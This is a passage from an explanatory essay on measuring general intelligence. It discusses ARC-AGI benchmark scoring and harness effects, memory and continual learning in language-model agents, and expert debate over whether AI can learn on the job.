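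H.M. still knew the words and facts he had learned before the operation, and intelligence tests draw on such knowledge, so his case doesn't show that intelligence needs no long-term memory. He could also learn some skills. Over three days, Milner had him trace a star he could see only in a mirror, and he improved even though he didn't remember having done it before. This fits the usual pattern. According to *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, damage to the hippocampus impairs memory for events but leaves facts and skills mostly intact.

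Suppose a man with H.M.'s condition has to open the same clicking lock every day for 100 days. He would need 22 tries each day. Someone who remembered the code would need 22 on the first day and one on each day after that, an average of 1.21. The two would do equally well on any single unfamiliar lock, so the length of the test determines how much long-term memory contributes to the score. A definition that covers a lifetime of problems would rate H.M. far lower than his IQ does, and so would Chollet's definition for any task that takes days to learn.

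### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that general intelligence has two parts. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized intelligence* is the knowledge and skill acquired through learning. Tests of vocabulary and general knowledge measure crystallized intelligence. Cattell thought that people use fluid intelligence to learn, so crystallized intelligence depends partly on past fluid intelligence and partly on schooling, interests and time.

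Mental abilities peak at different ages. In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine examined results from 48,537 people who took tests online, along with data from standard intelligence and memory tests. Some abilities, such as the speed of processing new information, peaked around the end of secondary school. Working memory declined from the thirties, while vocabulary didn't peak until middle age or later. The online results compare people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations may explain some of the pattern. But the range of peaks makes it hard to say when people are most intelligent without choosing which abilities to count.

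Humphreys's repertoire covers crystallized intelligence very well. Chollet's definition is closer to fluid intelligence, because it asks what a system can do beyond its existing knowledge. The engineer who can't learn anything new has plenty of crystallized intelligence and may still have some fluid intelligence, as her design for the unusual site suggests. A single score would hide the difference. It would be more informative to measure separately how well an agent solves problems with everything it has stored and how well it solves problems where its stored answers don't help. The second is harder to measure for a machine, because the tester has to know what the machine has stored.

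## Testing AI systems for efficiency on unfamiliar tasks

Testers rarely know what a language model has stored, because developers don't publish everything they trained it on. Chollet gets around this by inventing puzzles the model can't have seen. He published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024, has since produced two successors and tests new models on all three.

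Nobody can compute Chollet's formula, but the tests try to hold most of its terms steady. Each puzzle is new and comes with only a few examples, so every system gets the same small amount of experience. A solution should need only the basic knowledge that people seem to be born with. Differences in score should then reflect how well each system learns. The weakness is that the designers control what knowledge a puzzle requires, but not what a model already knows.

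### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids. In an invented example, each input grid contains several blue shapes, and each output grid contains the same shapes with the largest one turned red. The test-taker studies a few pairs, works out the rule and applies it to a new input. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

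AI systems did badly on the puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models brought little improvement. Scores rose in late 2024, when developers began to have models reason at length before answering. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles need more steps of reasoning and take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

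*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test, argues that training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. A developer can prepare a model for the private puzzles without having them. The model can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, a program can check the answers, and the developer can then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this training, the private puzzles closely resemble ones the model has already seen. The foundation believes something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

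Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as arrays of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours the numbers stood for. Yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC material. But the code is public and the model could have learned it from ordinary web pages, so this doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of practice puzzles, or that it had seen the private ones.

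### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and suspect that the block belongs in a hollow square on the far side. Players learn the controls in an easy first level, and later levels combine what they learned in earlier ones.

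The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This test is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring shared knowledge by program length. To limit the role of luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed easier opening levels. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

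The test has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses 55 of the private games for its competition and the other 55, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models. These tests require sending the games to the companies' servers, so there is some risk of a leak.

Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person can't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its model had just done badly, but the estimate is plausible, since a game could qualify with only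 two successes out of ten.

### The squared ratio

An agent's score on a level depends on a, the number of actions it took, and h, the human baseline for that level:

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is the median number of actions taken by testers who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. Comparing with people instead of blind search removes the need to estimate the size of the problem space.

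| Agent's actions, compared with the human baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |

Without squaring, an agent that needed twice as many actions as people would get half marks, which the foundation thought too generous. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first three of five levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games.

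Agents that perform differently can therefore get the same score. An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people take, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest.

An agent that beats the human baseline earns a bonus, but the paper is inconsistent about its size. The text gives a maximum score of 115% per level, while the printed formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. The revision of 20 April 2026 still contains both versions. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the third, and half as many on the last two. It scores 94% under the text and 100% under the printed formula. The discrepancy could affect how the best models rank, but it doesn't change the score of an agent that never beats people.

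To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as people on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished after that point would earn less than 4%. But an agent has to finish each level before starting the next. An agent that needed six times as many actions as people on the first of five levels, and would then have matched them on the other four, gets zero instead of about 94%.

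### Thinking is free

Only moves in the game count as actions. The agent can reason for any length of time, use tools and discard ideas without affecting its score. It could write its own simulation of the game, test a million moves there and then play only the ones that work.

The foundation recognises that data, time, computation and risk are all resources, but it uses the number of actions to represent them all. This works fairly well for data and risk, since each action brings new information and another chance to lose, but it doesn't work for time or computation. The score therefore fits Chollet's definition, which also leaves out computation, better than it fits Wang's.

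Leaving out thinking time also makes the comparison with people less fair. The testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they took. A person who knew that only actions counted might have spent longer thinking in order to take fewer actions. OpenAI points out that the models didn't know the scoring rule either, but they had no 20-minute limit.

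ARC Prize publishes costs separately from scores, and its *Leaderboard* plots one against the other and describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. Ranking by cost can reverse a ranking by score. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed three leading results on ARC-AGI-2. A system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro by a company called Poetiq scored 54% at $30 per puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20, and the winner of that year's competition, which used a different set of private puzzles, scored 24% at $0.20. The competition winner got about 67 times as many percentage points per dollar as Poetiq's system.

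### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3 at first. After the launch, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, no better than the best score in the launch paper. Scores rose quickly in the second half of 2026.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on semi-private games |
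|---|---|---|
| March (April revision of the paper) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

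A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools and stored notes. ARC Prize's results table doesn't show which harness produced each score. Its GPT-6 score of 99.95% matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% may come from that harness too. They shouldn't be compared directly with the July scores.

The squared ratio and the weights also make the rise look steeper. An agent that went from three times the human number of actions to the same number on every level would be three times as efficient, but its score would rise ninefold, from 11% to 100%. Even so, the best models failed nearly everything in March, and several were close to the maximum score by November.

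Some models still score much lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Practice with coloured-grid puzzles may have raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores, but the gaps could also arise because the ARC-AGI-3 games require a player to explore and to remember what it has learned.

### What the second harness changed

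OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple games. In July, the company reported two problems with the original harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

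OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes. The model kept its earlier reasoning, and when the history grew too long, the software summarised it (*compaction*) instead of deleting the oldest part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The foundation had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another, apparently because the harness contained a human idea that suited the first game.

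For GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for handling long tasks, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts (costs to the nearest $100):

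| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

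In both harnesses the cheapest run was the one with the most reasoning effort, perhaps because a model that thinks more wastes fewer turns. But the rankings by score and by cost differ: low effort came last by score and third by cost in the Standard harness, while high effort came first by score and third by cost in the Provider Adapter. Small gaps in score mean little because ARC Prize uses a single run instead of an average. All 12 runs also exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

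Astra used fewer actions than people but cost much more. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. The foundation estimates that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. It calculates the models' costs from retail prices, so Astra's costs would change if OpenAI changed its prices.

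OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it reports only the 99.9% score and says that the model has saturated the test. The foundation considers both harnesses informative, but thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should need only the Standard one. It calls Astra's results a major milestone, but doesn't claim that the model is AGI.

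The Provider Adapter score is more useful for deciding whether to use Astra, because that harness is closer to how the model works in practice. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, though it puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on its earlier reasoning.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* misleadingly describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. Rivals can't use OpenAI's features in their own models, but OpenAI offers them to its customers, and the foundation's policy allows other companies' models to use their own equivalents.

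### Learning, priors or memory

Better handling of memory explains part of the rise. Astra's score at maximum effort rose by 36 percentage points from one harness to the other. It isn't clear how much of this came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction. With reasoning effort set to "none", the score rose more, from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting switches off private reasoning, there was none to retain, so the gain must come from how the harness kept the history.

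But memory can't explain all of the improvement. In the foundation's provider-neutral test, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, even with both of OpenAI's settings on. The newer model must be better at the games themselves, either because it learns faster when it first encounters a game or because its training gave it more useful priors.

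There is some evidence that Astra learned while playing. It wrote notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next. In one game it noted the lengths of several sliding mechanisms and planned which to extend and which to retract. These details were specific to the game, so it must have worked them out during play. The private games also differ from the public ones by design. On the launch page, OpenAI quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra a "meaningful step change", including in how efficiently it learns.

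Training could still have helped a lot. Developers have had 25 public games to imitate since March, and could have generated thousands of similar ones. The foundation mainly guards against leaks of the private games. It requires companies not to keep test data, releases new versions of the test, and monitors the gap between public and private scores. None of these measures would reliably detect practice on similar games, which could raise both scores together. The gap is also hard to interpret, because the private games are harder than the public ones according to the launch paper, while the public games are harder than the semi-private ones according to the current policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper's description better.

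A test by the software company Agno, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, gives an idea of how much prior knowledge can help. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 without preparation and 96.42 after receiving notes that a stronger model had written. With the notes, it used a third as much text per game. The notes made the model far more efficient without making it a faster learner. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official test. Both companies were testing their own products, and nobody outside the foundation and its partners has the private games, so neither result shows how well a model would do on games new to both the model and its developers.

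The most likely explanation is that all three contributed, with memory accounting for much of the gap between the harnesses. The foundation could learn more by running older models, such as GPT-5.5, in the Provider Adapter. If they still scored close to zero, that would show how much the models themselves had improved.

Action counts could also help to separate learning from prior knowledge. A player who doesn't know a game needs some moves to find out how it works, and the launch paper describes an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules. A model that consistently came close to this minimum the first time it played each game would probably be recognising types of game it had practised. A model that explored a lot when a new mechanism appeared, and less when the mechanism returned in later levels, would show that it learns. An average of 51.7% fewer actions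 than the human baseline doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Another test would present the same kinds of problem in an unfamiliar form, such as written descriptions of objects linked in a network instead of coloured squares on a grid. If the model's score fell much more than the scores of people who faced the same change, that would suggest the model had relied on knowing the format. The most direct test would train two models that are identical except that one sees no grid puzzles or games in training, then compare how many actions each needs to solve the problems. Only a company that trains such models could easily run this test.

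## How language-model agents learn and remember

A language-model agent can keep what it learns in four places: the weights its developer set in training, the context window, notes or databases outside the model, and weights that someone updates after deployment. The choice of where to keep it can matter a great deal, as the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses suggests.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, covers all four with one formula:

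(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is everything the agent keeps outside them, such as notes. The experience e is what the agent has just seen or been told, and U is the procedure that uses e to update θ or s. If the weights are frozen, only s can change. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the field now treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context.

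### The four stores

A large model's weights are billions of numbers. In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. Afterwards, the weights help to compute every word the model produces, so it doesn't look facts up. What it learned lasts as long as anyone runs the model. The developer pays for training once and all users benefit, but the weights contain nothing about later events and nothing private, such as a customer's address. The model can also state falsehoods as fluently as facts.

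The context window holds instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. As the model produces each word, it compares its current position with the earlier text and gives more weight to the parts that seem relevant. The text stays until the conversation ends or the window fills.

The computation needed for a long context grows quickly. If each task adds 1,000 words and the agent rereads its whole history every time, it must read about 5 million words over 100 tasks and about 500 million over 1,000 tasks. Providers can reduce the computation by saving intermediate results. Software can also replace old text with a summary, but the summary may omit something important. Patel complained in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

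Notes outside the model can be text files, database entries or saved programs. To find a relevant note, the software may search for keywords or for *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings. It then copies the note into the context window. Notes last until someone deletes them, and writing, storing and searching them takes computing resources. This kind of memory can fail because the agent never wrote down the important fact, the search misses it, or the note is out of date.

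Updating the weights after deployment requires more training on examples or feedback from the agent's work. The new knowledge then takes up no room in the context window, and the agent doesn't have to search for it. But training costs money, and if the knowledge is private, each customer needs a separate set of weights. The best-known risk is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training destroys old abilities.

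### Forgetting after an update

A model with two weights can show how forgetting happens. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. With weights of 5 and 5, it correctly answers 10 when both inputs are 1. Someone then trains it to answer 9 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, training changes only the first weight, from 5 to 9. The model now answers 14 to the old question. Weights of 9 and 1 would give both right answers, but the new training didn't penalise errors on the old question.

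Mixing old examples into the new training reduces forgetting, but it requires more training. Another approach is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they updated only the memory slots used unusually heavily for the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

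This is good evidence that forgetting depends on how the weights are updated. But the method needs a model built with such memory slots, and remembering facts is a narrower test than keeping the skills of a working agent. Lin has since co-founded Engram, a start-up that, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

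### Stored memory against none

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on what they have stored. The tasks involved customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund in one episode, but the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. In a later episode, the agent has to pay the right amount, which appears only in its memory.

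Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded at tasks that depended on an earlier episode, though it succeeded at 83–100% of the others. With memory, it succeeded at 55–100% of the easiest dependent tasks. Harder tasks changed the fact before the agent needed it:

| Memory | Success when a fact had changed | Cost per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.46 |
| Full transcripts of earlier episodes | 95–100% | $1.26 |
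| Search by embeddings | 35–70% | $0.73 |
| Summary rewritten after each episode | 70–100% | $0.95 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100% | $0.66 |
| Fact store plus search | 50–80% | $1.11 |

The success figures are ranges across the three kinds of work, and the costs are for easy customer-support tasks. Search did badly because it returned old and new values together without showing which was newer. Adding search to the fact store made results worse by bringing the outdated values back.

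The agent also didn't always use the right fact after finding it. With search, the current value reached the context window in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number may be a little higher, because a human check found that the scoring program sometimes missed cases where the agent used the value in a different format.

The study is a preprint by two independent researchers, and each figure in the table comes from only ten short series of episodes. Without memory, the agent had no way to learn the fact, so its score of zero follows from the design. The differences between kinds of memory are more informative. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), reports a similar gap between remembering information and using it. Models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, scored only 40–60% on *MemoryArena* (2026),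 where agents must use what they learned in earlier sessions to complete later ones.

### Getting better over a series of tasks

An agent can remember a refund without getting better at handling refunds. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for improvement by giving agents series of related problems in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent formats. It may make up to 15 queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

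Each system also attempts every problem with no memory of the others. The *normalised gain* compares the two results:

gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

For example, if a system averages 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.6, or 25%. Comparing a system with itself prevents a strong model from getting credit for skill it already had. These were some of the results, averaged over the six fields:

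| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and searches for memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
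| Notepad the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best system made only about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong. In the disease-study problems, agents learned almost nothing and seemed misled by chance correlations.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Full history clearly did better than ACE and the GPT-5.4 notepad, but Mem0's gain equalled that of full history with the same model. Each series also had only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything. *EvoMemBench* (2026), a comparison of 15 memory methods, likewise found that long contexts were hard to beat, and that separate memory helped most when the context was insufficient or the task was difficult.

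*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on 120 professional tasks with five levels each. Later levels build on earlier work, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. To pass, it has to meet every requirement on a checklist that averages about 27 items. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. The agent keeps its notes from one task to the next.

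The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels and all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures show that the tasks were hard, but they are weak evidence about learning. A system that learned nothing between levels, and passed three quarters of those it reached, would complete about 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but that gain came from the chance to correct a failed submission, not from long-term memory.

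Comparing each agent with a copy that keeps nothing from earlier tasks would give better evidence of learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes this comparison on five series of 100 tasks, in which agents can save and revise reusable skills. The tasks also have to be unfamiliar. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that many tests use realistic settings whose rules a model may have already learned in training, so they don't really test new learning.

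### How much text a model and a child receive

Current language models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The organisers of BabyLM, an annual competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimated in their first call for papers that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. A model trained on 10 trillion words has therefore seen over 100,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard.

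The BabyLM competition's two main tracks limit training data to 10 million and 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best models in the smaller track averaged 42.3 across language tasks and measures of human-likeness, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline. In the larger track, no entry beat the best baseline's average of 43.5. That baseline was a version of the previous year's winner.

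On one test, models choose the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". Some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on this test as Llama 70B, a far larger model, but they did worse than both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tests. So about as many words as a child encounters seem to be enough for learning much of grammar, but not yet for everything else that language models learn from text.

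The comparison with children is imperfect because each side has advantages. Children also see and touch things and talk to people, and they inherit abilities from evolution. BabyLM models could go through their text up to ten times. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the fourth competition in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. It keeps both limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

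Charpentier and colleagues also found that these models were poor at learning from examples in the context window. They cite earlier work showing that the necessary mechanism, which finds an earlier pattern in the text and continues it, develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). So a large model's ability to learn a new task from three examples depends on having already learned from billions of tokens, which fits Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity".

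### Where the agent ends

An agent that keeps notes might need 12 queries to answer its first question about a database and only 3 to answer its 40th. Whether it has learned anything, and how efficiently, depends on what counts as the agent and when the measurement starts.

| What counts as the agent | Has it learned from the first 39 questions? | Experience charged |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | No, the weights haven't changed, and the notes are part of its environment | None |
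| The weights and a context window that the software clears after each question | Only during each question | The current question |
| The weights, context window and notes | Yes, it needs a quarter as many queries | 39 questions |
| The same, measured from the start of training | Yes | 39 questions and trillions of words |

The agent behaves identically in all four rows. Someone who wants to know what a developer's update changed would naturally evaluate the weights alone. A customer buys the whole system and should judge it with its notes. *Continual Learning Exam* counts notes and saved skills as part of the agent, but treats records in the applications the agent uses as part of the environment.

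In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes all the information he needs in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. By that standard, some agents' notes hardly qualify as memory. The agent that ignored the right value in 25 of 55 episodes didn't rely on its notes as Otto does.

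It also matters who wrote the notes. If an agent discovered the database's quirks and recorded them, the notes are evidence that it learned. If a stronger model wrote them, as in Agno's test, they are more like the lock code on a slip of paper. Testers can treat notes from others as priors and the agent's own notes as learning.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls "learning" within the context window a misnomer if learning requires a permanent change to the system. It attributes a model's success at new tasks to patterns from its training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the loss of everything learned in a conversation to anterograde amnesia, the condition of the patient H.M.

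But training can't have supplied the hidden structure of a database that Asawa and colleagues invented for their test. An agent that answers later questions with fewer queries because of earlier ones has acquired a skill, at least for the rest of the conversation. Chollet's definition sets no minimum duration for a skill, though Humphreys's requires storage. The comparison with amnesia is also limited, because what an agent learns in context is lost only if the harness discards the transcript. Otherwise, software can load the transcript again the next day for the agent to reread, which nobody could do for H.M.

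As with design and evolution, whether to count training data as experience depends on what the model is being compared with. If it is compared with a child, leaving out the training data hides most of what the model needed. But counting every word would exaggerate the difference, because most of those trillions of words have nothing to do with databases, and Chollet's measure of experience ignores irrelevant information.

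### The dispute over learning on the job

Patel argued in a 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten. His human editors improved because they noticed small things and learned what his audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them at the end.

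He compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. He thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* replies that context and notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The experiments support this for facts that an agent can write down, and the customer-support agents needed only a store that overwrote old values. The evidence is weaker for the gradual improvement Patel wanted from an editor. The best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. However, the ranking includes no people, so it doesn't show how far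 the system was behind an employee.

Another reply is that developers can retrain their models often. In a comment on Patel's essay, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, described models retrained weekly and eventually daily, partly on data from their own work. He gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that monthly training on successful user sessions might produce very powerful coding agents, but denies that this is continual learning. In Patel's example, a general monthly update might make a model better at editing podcasts, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the model one podcaster's preferences within a week.

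Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is fundamentally unlike human learning. He thought people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. In his view, AI systems could do the same, but they were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt. He thought both weaknesses were matters of degree and were shrinking. He also thought that when AI agents failed at programming, the cause was usually something other than poor learning, such as confusion, so better learning wouldn't necessarily help them most.

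The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He expected that solving it would produce a new type of AI rather than a better version of existing language models. This is compatible with much of what Patel says, because models can keep getting better at more tasks through training without learning each customer's preferences.

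In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI companies wouldn't need to train models in advance to make PowerPoint slides if they expected the models to learn on the job soon. But companies might do this even if every copy of a model could learn the skill itself, because training it once and giving it to millions of copies may be cheaper. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people at it might take another five to ten years.

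Researchers remained divided. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he agreed with Patel about continual learning, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sounded more hopeful that August. In May 2026 the researcher Andrew Lampinen still thought people were better than AI at continual learning, but argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field had focused on the wrong problems.

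Part of the dispute is about the word "intelligence". Patel wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, not because of "raw intelligence". Greenblatt replied that many people would count the speed of learning on the job as part of intelligence, as Chollet's definition does. He estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 computer operations, and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, over 3,000 times as many. He argued that existing computers would be enough to make an AI vastly superhuman if it could match the best human learners while using the same amount of computation per experience as they do. He therefore expected AI systems either to keep learning less from each experience than people do or to need more computation to learn as much.

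## Whether efficient problem-solving amounts to general intelligence

One could claim that a system has general intelligence if it solves a wide enough range of problems efficiently enough, and that nothing else is needed. Learning and memory would then matter only when they help solve problems. This claim is one way to settle disputes about what belongs to intelligence, such as the one between Patel and Greenblatt.

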